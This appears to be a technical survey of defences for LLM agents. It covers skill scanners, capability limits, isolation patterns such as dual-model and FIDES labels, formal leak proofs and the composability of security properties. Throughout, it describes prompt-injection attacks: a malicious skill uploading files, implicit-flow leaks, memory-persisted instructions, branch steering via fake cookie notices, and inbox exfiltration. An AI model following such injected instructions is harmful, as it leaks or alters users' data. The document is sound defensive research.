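Scanners often disagree about which skills to flag, partly because they inspect different things. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills and found that 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. VirusTotal combines the results of many antivirus programs, which look for known malware, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector examines a skill's instructions for risks such as excessive authority. A skill can easily have one of these problems without the other.

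Scanners also struggle because legitimate and malicious skills can take the same actions, such as installing helper programs and asking for access keys. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 scanner set-ups on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. The best, the full version of Sentry Skill Scanner, found 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 benign ones. VirusTotal flagged only four benign skills but found just 21.6% of the malicious ones.

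Malicious skills are rare on public registries, so most of the skills Sentry flagged there would probably be harmless. If these error rates held for the 98,380 skills in Liu, Chen and colleagues' study, Sentry would find about 154 of the 157 known malicious skills and wrongly flag about 23,000 others. A reviewer would have to examine roughly 150 harmless skills for each malicious one.

A scanner's score on one test set is also a poor guide to its score on another. VirusTotal's detection rate rose from 21.6% to 87.9% when Guo and colleagues tested it only on the 703 malicious skills they had collected from real registries, because most of those delivered ordinary malware. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), one version of Cisco's scanner found just 2.5% of the malicious skills in a test set drawn from separate sources.

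More context removes many false alarms. Holzbauer and colleagues took 2,887 cases in which two scanners had flagged a skill, and used a language model to compare each skill with the documentation and code of the project around it. Only 15 of these flagged cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. Two reviewers also inspected 18 of the flagged repositories and judged them all benign.

This check mainly shows that a skill fits its surroundings, and an attacker can arrange that fit. Liu, Chen and colleagues found a malicious copy of a legitimate presentation skill, with three added lines that made it upload the user's files. The copy would seem to belong in a project about presentations. The 0.52% figure is therefore good evidence that scanners raise too many alarms, but weaker evidence that the other skills are safe.

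Observing a skill's effects seems to work better than only reading the skill. *SkillSentry* (2026) tests whether an effect disappears when the skill is disabled, and whether the advertised task needs that effect. On one benchmark, it found 96% of harmful skills and wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of benign ones, while other model-based scanners wrongly flagged 43% to 54%. Truong-Le and colleagues combined file scans, sandbox records and a language model's judgement. Their system wrongly flagged 5 of 60 benign skills, compared with 33 for Cisco's default scanner, but found slightly fewer malicious skills (85% compared with 91%).

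Better models may also help. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports that the scanner AI-Infra-Guard scores above 0.98 on F1, a measure lowered by both missed attacks and false alarms, with the strongest models. Guo and colleagues measured the same scanner at 0.856 with a smaller model, but the two tests used different skills, so the model may not account for the whole difference. Even a 5% false alarm rate would mean about 5,000 wrong flags on a registry of 100,000 skills, which is too many to act on automatically but perhaps few enough for people to review.

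### Can a developer verify that a model lacks an ability?

Because a component can misuse access it legitimately has, a developer might also want to limit its model's competence. A component that reads invoices doesn't need to know how to write malware or to follow instructions unrelated to invoices.

A limit on a model's abilities is harder to check than a limit on its permissions. The developer can confirm that the reader component has no email tool by inspecting the harness. But a model's weights, the numbers set by training, contain no comparable list of abilities. The developer has to test for an ability, and a model that fails the test may still show the ability when given a different prompt.

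*Unlearning* is further training intended to remove knowledge from a finished model. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) cites earlier research which found that targeted retraining can often restore the knowledge, and that much of it may remain in the weights. A model can therefore fail every question on a subject and still contain the knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) explores localising knowledge within a model so that developers can remove it, and *LACUNA* (2026) offers a way to test how precisely unlearning methods locate the knowledge they are meant to remove.

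Leaving the knowledge out of the training data seems to work better. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues in which filtering the training documents of a 6.9-billion-parameter model made it ten times more resistant to hostile retraining than the best safeguards added after training. Developers can inspect the data, though the paper notes that early language models sometimes had knowledge that seemed to be absent from their training data. Only developers who train their own models can use this approach, and most agent systems use general models from a few companies. A model with a search tool may also be able to look up what its training left out.

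Another possibility is to train a model for one task so that it ignores other instructions. In *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, Suri and McCrae (2025) took three small models with no general training in following instructions and trained them only to summarise product reviews. They then injected commands to add a word or reveal the date. The small models followed these commands 10% to 25% of the time, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older general model that they had trained on the same reviews, followed them every time.

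The specialists also wrote much worse summaries than GPT-3.5 Turbo by the paper's measure, although that measure favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo because GPT-3.5 had written the reference summaries. The specialist with the best summaries was the easiest to hijack. Some of the specialists' apparent resistance may therefore be due to a lack of ability.

Developers can also make a model more resistant to prompt injection without limiting it to one task. *SecPO* (2026) describes training that cut the success rate of attacks adapted to the defence from 81.3% to 8.8% on multi-step tasks. The attacks and models differ from Suri and McCrae's, so the results do not show whether training or narrowing works better.

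Narrow training can make test results misleading. In *PromptSleuth* (2025), a small model trained to detect prompt injections was almost perfect on familiar attacks but much worse on new styles of attack. A developer who tested it only on familiar attacks would have judged it ready for use.

Narrow competence also gives little protection against an injection that stays within the component's task. In one *SecPO* test, a user asks for a patient's diagnosis and the injected text asks for a plausible but incorrect one. A model that could only diagnose patients could still follow the injected instruction. Such attacks succeeded 58.8% of the time against the undefended model and 12.3% after the training. Similarly, a line in a supplier's file could make the invoice assistant's reader report the wrong amount, even if the reader could only read invoices and had permission to open only that file.

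## Which arrangements of components limit what an injected instruction can do?

A line in a supplier's file may still manipulate the invoice reader, however tightly a developer restricts it. The harm depends on where the reader's answer goes and what the next component can do with it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their designs on the rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action that could harm the system or its surroundings. The rule covers what the agent passes on as well as the tools it calls, so the agent should not be able to leak data through a link in its answer or pass instructions to an agent that runs later.

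They doubt that a general-purpose agent can reliably follow this rule while both the agent and its defences depend on current language models. They therefore describe six patterns for more limited agents, each of which rules out some tasks to limit what an injection can do.

### Six patterns

| Pattern | What it separates | What an attacker can still do | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Steer the choice towards another action on the list, if the attacker can write the request | Requests the developer did not foresee |
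| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the contents of a planned call, such as an email's text | Tasks in which one result decides the next step |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer | Make that model misjudge that document | Tasks that need several documents side by side |
| Dual model | One model plans and holds the tools, and another reads untrusted text without any tools | Corrupt the text that the reading model produces | Tasks in which the planner must know what the text says |
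| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program for the whole task, and ordinary software runs it | Corrupt values that the program handles | Tasks the model cannot write out in advance |
| Context minimisation | The harness deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the database query that the model made from the request | Replies that depend on how the user put the request |

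A shop's chatbot could use the action-selector pattern with three actions: sending a link to the customer's last order, pointing to the password settings page, and pointing to the payment settings page. The model only matches a request to an action, so text in the order never reaches the model. The pattern works badly for open-ended jobs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that finds every tax document on a computer and moves them all to one folder. If the developer hard-codes the commands, the assistant loses most of its ability to recognise tax documents, which was the reason for using a language model.

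Context minimisation defends against injections by the user, whom the other patterns largely trust. Suppose a customer tries to get a large discount by injecting an instruction into a car dealer's chatbot. The model first turns the message into a search for current offers. The harness then deletes the message, and the model writes the quote from the search results alone.

### A malicious file in the invoice folder

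In the single-agent version of the invoice assistant, the attacker needs to fool one model once, because the model that reads the injected line can also open other files and send email. The map-reduce version divides the work like this:

```
file 1 --> reader --> yes / no --+
file 2 --> reader --> yes / no --+--> list of invoices --> mailer --> accounting
file 3 --> reader --> yes / no --+
```

The harness starts a fresh reader for each file. A reader has no tools, sees only that file and may return only "yes" or "no". The harness discards anything else. If file 2 contains the line telling the assistant to email the other files to a stranger, the model reading it has neither those files nor an email tool. Even if the line fools the model, the harness still accepts only "yes" or "no". At worst, the harness counts the malicious file as an invoice, which its author could also have achieved by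 putting a real invoice in the folder. The malicious file cannot affect how the other readers judge their files.

This limit holds only if the mailer never reads the files' text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues have a second language model write and send the email. If that model opened the matching files to summarise them, an attacker's file that passed as an invoice could get its injected line to a model with an email tool. A safe version could have ordinary software attach the files. If accounting wants a summary, the readers could return the amount as a number and pick the supplier from an approved list. A reader that reports the supplier's name in free text, as in the earlier orchestrated version, again gives injected text a way to reach the mailer.

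The restriction also prevents some useful work. Readers that each see one file and answer yes or no cannot detect that two suppliers have billed the company for the same delivery.

### When the plan holds but its contents change

Many tasks need more than a yes or no. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an employee who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. Under plan-then-execute or code-then-execute, the model writes something like this before it sees the calendar:

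```
schedule = read_calendar(today)
body     = format_with_model(schedule)
send_email(to = boss, text = body)
```

Anyone who can send the employee a calendar invitation can put text into `schedule`. That text cannot add a fourth step or change the recipient, because the plan fixed both before any outside text arrived. Security researchers call this *control-flow integrity*. But the injected text can still change the content of the email, for example by leaving out a meeting or adding a request that the boss approve a payment, and the email would come from the employee's own account.

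*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes the same gap in an assistant that finds a company report on the web and emails a summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website can turn the summary into a phishing message, which the assistant then emails as planned.

A plan can also be too loose to protect anything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that if an agent commits only to the commands for finding and moving files, injected text that can choose the files and the destination could still make it search for sensitive documents and copy them to a public drive. The plan has to fix inputs like these as well as the tools.

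The harness also has to enforce the plan. In some of the systems that Del Rosario and colleagues describe, each step goes to another agent, which chooses its own tool calls. They recommend giving that agent only the tools it needs for its current step, so an agent working out a total has a calculator but no access to email. They also recommend letting the planner revise its plan when a step fails, which makes the system less rigid. But if the planner reads a web page to find out why a step failed, it has read untrusted text, and an attacker may influence the rest of the plan.

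In the dual-model pattern, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues credit to a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison, the planner holds the tools and never sees untrusted content. To get information from an email, it queries a *quarantined* model, which has no tools, and the harness stores the answer in a named variable. The planner can write "send the contents of variable 1 to the boss" without seeing those contents, which the harness fills in when it makes the call. Map-reduce is a simple case of this pattern. Code-then-execute extends the pattern by having the planner write a complete program, as in CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues.

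The quarantined model can still leak confidential information if it has access to any. To draft a reply to a customer, it may need both the customer's email and the company's private notes. An instruction in the email could make it copy the notes into the draft, perhaps in invisible characters. The planner would then send the draft without reading it.

### Labels on data

In *information-flow control*, the harness labels every piece of data, carries the labels along as components combine the data, and checks them before each tool call. The idea dates from the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES.

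FIDES uses two kinds of label. An *integrity* label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a *confidentiality* label lists the people who may read it. If a component makes a new item *z* from *x* and *y*, the labels combine as follows:

- *z* is trusted only if both *x* and *y* are trusted.
- readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*), so only people who may read both sources may read the result.

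FIDES cannot trace which words in a context window influenced a model's output, so it gives the output the combined label of everything in the window. If Alice, Ben and Chloe may read a contract, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read a price list, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of the two.

Before a tool call, the harness can apply either or both of two policies. The *trusted action* policy allows the call only if the decision to make it came from trusted data. The developer can also require particular inputs, such as an email's recipient, to come from trusted data, while allowing untrusted text in the body. The *permitted flow* policy allows a message to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read everything in it. If this policy is used alone, an injected instruction can still cause a message to be sent, but it can't reveal anything the recipients aren't permitted to read.

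Under these rules, an ordinary agent that opens one supplier's file can take no consequential action afterwards, because its whole context window becomes untrusted. FIDES avoids this by borrowing the dual-model idea of putting untrusted results into variables, so the planner's context stays trusted. The planner can still open a variable if it needs to see the contents, but the restrictions then apply.

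The planner can also ask a quarantined model a narrower question. Suppose a user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and add any requested meeting to the calendar. The planner asks whether there is a request and allows only a yes or no answer. FIDES records this restriction along with the label, and a policy can accept one untrusted bit where it would reject untrusted free text. An attacker can then cause a false calendar entry but cannot make the assistant send a file.

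The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes newer systems that track influence more precisely. One of them, Agent-Sentry, checks whether untrusted sources affected the sensitive inputs of a tool call. This precision could allow harmless actions that FIDES would block.

All of this assumes that the user, the planner's model and the tools are trustworthy, and that someone has labelled the data correctly. It therefore addresses attacks by outsiders who write a file or an email. A malicious skill puts its instructions directly into the planner's context, where these labels offer no protection if the harness treats installed skills as trusted.

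### Why two models leak, and when labels stop the leak

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) tests such designs by mathematical proof. It describes 25 small agents in Isabelle/HOL, software that checks every step of a proof, and examines whether an injection could make each agent reveal anything it otherwise would not.

The last condition matters because useful agents disclose information on purpose. An assistant that sends its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting would fail a test that forbade all disclosure. Dongol instead compares each agent with a *reference agent* that follows the same plan under the same permissions, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. An agent leaks a pair of possible secrets, *s*₁ and *s*₂, if the attacker can send the same input in both cases and observe different results. The agent is *relatively secure* if

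leaks(agent) ⊆ leaks(reference agent),

where the reference agent may receive a different input from the attacker. An injected "send your calendar" passes this test, because a genuine meeting request would have produced the same calendar. "Also include the password reset code" fails it, since no email makes the reference agent send the code.

Dongol lets the attacker choose how the model misbehaves, so a finding that an agent is secure does not depend on the model being hard to fool. Three of his agents use the dual-model pattern. In each, the user has private notes and the attacker sends an email.

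Without tags, an injected instruction can leak the notes. Under the plan, the quarantined model writes a reply using both the notes and the email, and the system sends that reply to the attacker. The injected text makes the quarantined model quote the notes. Separating the models prevents an extra tool call, because the planner never sees the email and makes only the calls in its plan, but it doesn't restrict what the planned call contains.

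**With tags**, the harness marks the notes as private, along with any answer the quarantined model gives after receiving them. A monitor refuses to send private values, so nothing reaches the attacker, whatever the quarantined model does. But the legitimate reply also used the notes, so the monitor refuses to send that too, and the assistant cannot do its job. The notes can still leak if the attacker sees the contents of refused requests, for example in an error message.

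Data can leak despite tags if the plan branches on the quarantined model's answer. For example, a plan might ask the quarantined model a question and send the attacker a 1 or a 0, depending on the answer. Both numbers are fixed in the plan and public, so they pass the tag check. The injected text makes the quarantined model answer according to what the notes contain. The number the attacker receives therefore reveals one fact about the notes, and repeating the exchange could reveal more.

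Tags miss this last leak because no private value travels to the attacker, who instead learns something from which of two harmless messages is sent. Researchers call this an *implicit flow*. Costa and colleagues state that the formal guarantee behind FIDES does not cover such flows. They consider ruling them out too restrictive, because it would in practice forbid nearly every outward action after an agent had read a secret. CaMeL has a strict mode, meant to close this gap, that also tags values with the conditions that led to them, but Dongol did not model it.

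### When to take tools away

Dongol also proved a general result that closely matches Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' rule. If, when the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call, then no injection can add a leak, whatever the plan. The proof assumes that each injected instruction makes a single tool call, that the secrets do not affect when the model follows it, and that the attacker sees the messages but not their timing.

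Withdrawing an agent's email tool protects private data only if it happens early enough. If the agent reads the attacker's email, then a secret, and only then loses the tool, an injected instruction can make it email the secret before the tool is withdrawn. Withdrawing the tool between the two reads is still too late to protect any private data already in the agent's memory.

An assistant that has to answer emails cannot give up its email tool as soon as it reads one. It could ask the user for approval instead, but the form of the approval matters. If the user approves "the next email", an injected call can use up that approval to send private data, and the user's own reply never goes out. If the user approves an exact text, an injected call can send only that text. (An attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether the private data happened to match it.)

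An assistant that handles one request after another eventually needs its tools back. Dongol shows that returning them while the old email is still in the context window recreates the leak, and that returning them with a fresh context is safe under his assumptions. A fresh context is not enough if the agent keeps a long-term memory, which the harness also has to treat as untrusted text. In a 2024 attack on ChatGPT that he models, a web page made the assistant store an instruction and load it in later conversations.

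These proofs cover only confidentiality, so the analysis would not flag an injection that changed the bank account number in the invoice summary. They also don't cover multi-agent systems or the many agents in use whose model chooses each step as it goes.

### What isolation costs

Costa and colleagues measured security and usefulness on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted injections. The table shows their results with GPT-4o. The last four columns give the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

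| Agent | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, checks switched off | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The two FIDES rows use the same model and the same variables. With the checks off, the planner sometimes opened a variable, read the injected text and followed it. With the checks on, GPT-4o was as susceptible to injection as before, but the harness blocked the resulting calls. The protection came from narrow permissions and fixed connections between the components.

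Two choices in the evaluation limit what can be concluded from the zeros. Costa and colleagues knew in advance which fields the benchmark's attacks use and labelled them all as untrusted, whereas a company would have to guess. They also did not count attacks that altered text without changing the agent's actions or breaking confidentiality, which is the gap in the calendar example.

FIDES completes about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than an ordinary agent under the same checks. An ordinary agent with no checks completes about 84% of tasks on average over the four settings, while FIDES completes 50%. Part of this loss is deliberate, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy exists to prevent. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or making unnecessary calls, and a better model reduces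 those. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons make the unprotected agent look better than it is. In practice, products like GitHub Copilot ask the user to approve consequential actions, and people who see too many requests start approving them without reading them. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measure how much an agent can do without asking. On AgentDojo with o3-mini, an agent that needs approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without any approvals. FIDES, which asks only when a call fails the label check, completed 50.1%.

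Kolluri and colleagues' own system, Prudentia, completed 59.1% of tasks. It extends FIDES by giving the planner the labels and policies, so the planner can look for actions that the checks will allow, and by letting it ask the user to endorse a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. Endorsement makes everything in the email trusted, including any injection, so security then depends on the user noticing the injection. Kolluri and colleagues assume that users would stop harmful actions, and they leave the design of the approval screen to later work.

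On WASP, a web-browsing benchmark, injections diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website, and never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent in every comparison, because injected text no longer distracted the planner. However, the users in this test only wanted to post a comment or upvote a post. Neither task requires the planner to read what strangers have written, so isolating it from that text hinders it very little.

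Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are a much harder case, because they normally choose each click from what they see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planner write the whole plan without seeing the screen, with a branch for each situation it could foresee, such as a cookie notice covering the page. A separate vision model looked at the screen and answered questions written into the plan. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo.

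With five attempts at each task, the isolated agent kept up to 57% of the unprotected agent's performance. On the 109 tasks used for the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it succeeded 28% of the time with a single attempt. Most of the difference between set-ups came from the planner. Three screen-reading agents scored within 3.3 percentage points of one another, while the best of nine planners solved 12 of 17 tasks and weaker ones left out branches they later needed. A more competent planner therefore makes an isolated system more useful, but the limit on injected actions doesn't depend on how competent the planner is.

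The blind plan stops an attacker from adding steps, but the vision model still chooses between the branches. Foerster and colleagues exploited this in an attack they call *branch steering*, placing a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan contained a step for closing cookie notices, the vision model reported the fake one's position, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's website. Label checks are difficult to apply here because a click at the same point on the screen might close a notice, delete a file or open a malicious page. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and using a second model to confirm each answer, but versions of the attack got past both defences.

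## Can components that are each safe form an unsafe system?

Components that are each safe can form an unsafe system, and proving this takes only three capabilities and one rule. Security researchers encountered the problem in the 1980s, when they tried to build trustworthy military computers from separately verified parts. They also identified guarantees that still hold in the combined system.

### Two secure systems that leak when connected

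A military computer may serve users with different clearances. In the simplest case, some inputs and outputs are secret and the rest are public. Goguen and Meseguer defined *noninterference* to describe when such a system keeps its secrets. A system satisfies it if deleting the secret inputs from any sequence of inputs never changes the public outputs. The secret inputs then have no effect on anything a public user can see.

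This definition suits only deterministic systems, in which the inputs determine the outputs. For other systems, Sutherland proposed a related test, which requires that a public user can never use what they observe to rule out any possible sequence of secret inputs.

*Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that connecting two secure systems can destroy this kind of security. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report McCullough co-wrote, gives an example. Systems A and B each count the secret messages they send and receive. At some point A sends B a public "stop" signal, and each system then publicly reports whether its count is odd or even.

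Neither system reveals anything alone. Each secret input raises A's count by one, but so does each secret message A sends, and A can send these at any time. A public user who sees "odd" therefore learns nothing about how many secret inputs arrived.

Now connect the systems so that each one's secret messages go to the other. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of secret inputs that reach A and B from outside, and *m* the number of secret messages between them. Then

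count(A) = *a* + *m* and count(B) = *b* + *m*, so count(A) − count(B) = *a* − *b*.

The messages that previously hid the secret inputs now cancel out. If one system reports "odd" and the other "even", the public user knows that somebody outside has sent a secret input. This leak is small, but Brackin and colleagues warn that several slightly leaky systems can combine into a very leaky one.

The example depends on messages flowing in both directions. *The composability of non-interference* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition without such feedback. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) found that a family of related properties generally survive when one system feeds the next but often fail when output also flows back. These results favour one-way pipelines, such as the map-reduce invoice assistant, over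 an orchestrator that exchanges messages with its sub-agents.

### Capabilities that unlock one another

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, extended the question to AI agents using a simpler model that includes only capabilities, not messages or timing. Each capability is a node, and a rule *S* → *T* means that a system with every capability in *S* also gains those in *T*. In Spera's travel example, an agent can book a flight only once it has both an optimised price and a completed visa check. An arrow between two nodes cannot represent this joint requirement, so Spera uses a *hypergraph*, in which one arrow can start from several nodes.

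The *closure* of a set *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything the system can reach from *A*. To compute it, start with *A*, apply every rule whose preconditions are all present, and repeat until nothing new appears. The developer also chooses a set *F* of forbidden capabilities. A set *A* is safe if

cl(*A*) ∩ *F* = ∅,

and the *safe region* is the collection of all safe sets.

Take three nodes: read files, send data and leak. The only rule is {read, send} → {leak}, and *F* = {leak}.

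| Starting set | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| {read} | {read} | Yes |
| {send} | {send} | Yes |
| {read, send} | {read, send, leak} | No |

The two sets are each safe but their union is unsafe, which proves the theorem. The result depends on having a rule with more than one precondition, joined by "and". If every rule had a single precondition, each reachable capability would trace back through a chain of rules to one starting capability. The component that supplied that starting capability could then have reached the same result alone, and testing the components separately would have revealed the danger.

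Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old; his contribution is to apply it to agents. His *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) shows that his model is equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, a rule language from database research.

Any subset of a safe set of capabilities is also safe. If *B* ⊆ *A*, every rule that fires from *B* also fires from *A*, so cl(*B*) ⊆ cl(*A*). If nothing in cl(*A*) is forbidden, nothing in cl(*B*) is either. Removing a component therefore never creates a danger in this model, since Spera's rules don't let one capability block another. In a real system, removing a monitor or an approval screen can create one.

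A *minimal unsafe set* is an unsafe set that becomes safe when any one member is removed, as {read, send} does. A coalition of agents is unsafe exactly when their combined capabilities include a minimal unsafe set. If the combined set includes one, it can reach at least everything the minimal set can, so it is also unsafe. If the combined set is unsafe, removing members one at a time while keeping the remainder unsafe must eventually leave a minimal unsafe set.

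Combining the capabilities in this way assumes that the agents can use them all together. This is nearly true of skills that share a context window. But the rule would wrongly flag the map-reduce invoice assistant as unsafe because one component reads files and another sends email, even though the harness lets only a "yes" or "no" through from the readers. To avoid this, the developer could treat free-text communication between components as a separate capability and add it to the rule's preconditions.

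Another cause of false alarms is that capabilities in Spera's model never expire, so it cannot represent Dongol's monitor, which withdraws the email tool when an agent first reads untrusted text. Missing a real harm is more dangerous than a false alarm. If nobody has written a rule for a harmful combination, the closure will not contain the harm and the system will look safe.

### The lethal trifecta

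A dangerous combination can also pass a check of every pair. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent three things at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. As a rule, this is

{private data, untrusted content, outside communication} → {data theft}.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) goes through the pairs for an email assistant. An attacker sends a spam email telling the assistant to forward the user's inbox.

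| What the assistant has | What it lacks | Why the theft fails |
|---|---|---|
| Private data, outside communication | Untrusted content | It processes email only from trusted senders, so it never reads the attacker's instruction |
| Untrusted content, outside communication | Private data | It has nothing sensitive to send |
| Untrusted content, private data | Free outside communication | It can write only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft |

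Each pair is safe from this attack, but the three together are not. The same construction works at any size. For example, a rule with ten preconditions can leave every group of nine safe. A check limited to pairs, or to groups of any other fixed size, therefore cannot catch every unsafe combination.

The trifecta includes reading untrusted content, while in the three-node example reading files and sending data were enough for a leak, because the two involve different attackers. An outsider needs the agent to read untrusted content, but someone who writes a malicious skill does not, so the two attackers call for different rules.

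Willison worries most that users will assemble the trifecta themselves. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, encourages people to mix tools from different makers. When researchers find an attack on a single product, its vendor can usually close the route the data escapes by, but no vendor controls the combinations that users make. Sometimes a single tool provides the whole trifecta. GitHub's official connector could read both private code and public issues, which anyone can write, and it could publish what it found in a pull request.

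The trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison notes in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). Meta's rule extends the third property to include changing anything outside the agent, and allows an unsupervised agent at most two of the three properties in a session. Willison welcomed this, but later added to the post an objection that untrusted input and the power to change things can together do harm without any private data. For example, a stranger's comment might make an agent that maintains a public web page publish false payment details. If the developer forbids unauthorised changes as well as leaks, these two properties form a minimal unsafe set.

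### Errors in the paper's further claims

Spera builds several other results on his model, and some of them are wrong. His own three-node example refutes the claim that the number of capabilities gained is *submodular*, meaning that a new capability adds less the more a system already has. The closure sizes are

|cl({read})| = 1, |cl({send})| = 1, |cl({read, send})| = 3.

Sending data adds one capability to an empty set but two to a system that can already read files, so the closure of both together has three capabilities. Submodularity would limit it to two. In his proof, Spera treats the size of a closure as a rank function, a mathematical measure with diminishing returns, but closure sizes don't always have diminishing returns. Submodularity fails for the same reason his main theorem holds, which is that capabilities can together unlock something that none of them unlocks alone.

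This matters because he uses submodularity to support a greedy method, which always adds the capability with the largest immediate gain. He says this method achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible total. Suppose a developer can add two tools. Two of those available unlock nothing separately but 100 further capabilities together, while two others unlock one further capability each. The greedy method picks the second pair and gains 4 capabilities, counting the tools themselves, while the best choice gains 102.

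We can decide whether a given set *B* is a minimal unsafe set by computing cl(*B*) to confirm that it contains something forbidden, then leaving out each member of *B* in turn and confirming that the closure of the rest is safe. Smaller subsets don't need checking, because every subset of a safe set is safe. This takes |*B*| + 1 closure computations, and Spera gives a fast algorithm for computing a closure. Spera also claims that the problem is coNP-complete, but since this method is fast, that can be true only if P = NP, which would mean that fast methods exist for a huge class of problems thought to be hard.

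The main difficulty is the number of minimal unsafe sets, which can be very large. Suppose a leak takes 20 steps, and each step can use either of two tools that no other step uses. Every combination of one tool per step is a minimal unsafe set, so 40 tools produce 2²⁰ of them, more than a million. Spera proposes computing the full list in advance and checking each new coalition against it, but a developer can determine whether one particular system is safe with a single closure computation. Minimal unsafe sets are more useful for showing which components to separate.

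A further error affects what Spera calls the safe audit surface, a map of the capabilities an agent could safely acquire. His proof that the map is complete assumes that every safe addition is the only missing precondition of some rule. In the three-node example, an agent with no capabilities could safely add either reading or sending, but it lacks both of the rule's preconditions, so neither is the only one missing. The map can therefore leave out safe options. It also covers only single additions, and two that are safe separately may be unsafe together.

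### What the theorem leaves open

These errors don't affect the three-node proof, but that proof shows only that unsafe combinations can exist. Spera examined 900 records of tasks involving several tools, from two public benchmarks, and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. Harmless steps of this kind are also common, such as booking a flight after checking both price and visa, so the figure does not estimate how often combinations are dangerous.

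The closure also doesn't show whether a model will use the capabilities it can reach. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured both frequency and use in a public skill registry. They conclude that the installed skills determine which capabilities are available, while the model determines whether they are used.

### Properties that survive composition

McCullough's answer to the odd-and-even problem was a stronger property, *restrictiveness*. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990) describes it as composable, meaning that if every component has it, the whole system does too. Brackin and colleagues define it in terms of what a public user can distinguish. A restrictive component must accept any input at any time. If two of its possible states look the same to a public user, they must still look the same after receiving inputs that look the same to that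 user. Any output possible from one state must also have a possible counterpart from the other that looks the same, and the resulting states must look the same too.

A secret input therefore cannot change anything that later affects public behaviour. System B fails this test. If a secret input arrives immediately before "stop", B has no time to disguise it with a secret message, so its public report differs from the one "stop" alone would have produced.

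Connecting restrictive components preserves restrictiveness because one component's outputs become another's inputs. If A's possible outputs look the same to a public user, then B receives inputs that look the same, and B's states continue to look the same. The same reasoning applies to every message, even when the components form a loop. For the deterministic machines that Goguen and Meseguer studied, restrictiveness and noninterference are the same property, so the odd-and-even failure cannot occur. Language-model agents usually choose their outputs with some randomness, so this result does not apply to them.

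Brackin and colleagues also show how to include an untrusted program. They assign it a security level and let it receive information only from that level or below and send information only to that level or above. The program is then restrictive whatever it does within those limits, so even a malicious one cannot reveal secrets to public users. The harness could enforce the same limits on a language model, much as FIDES does with its confidentiality labels.

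These limits also block harmless replies, as tags did in Dongol's proofs. In *Applying noninterference to composition of systems*, Shi, McDermid and Moffett (1993) warned that composable properties may demand too much of individual components. They proposed accounting for the actual connections between components by stating what each one relies on and guarantees.

### What could a contract for a language model promise?

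Such a statement is an *assume-guarantee contract*. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the notation ⟨*A*⟩ *C* ⟨*G*⟩ to mean that component *C* guarantees *G* as long as assumption *A* holds. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a refund agent that assumes a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and guarantees to keep each refund within the authorised limit.

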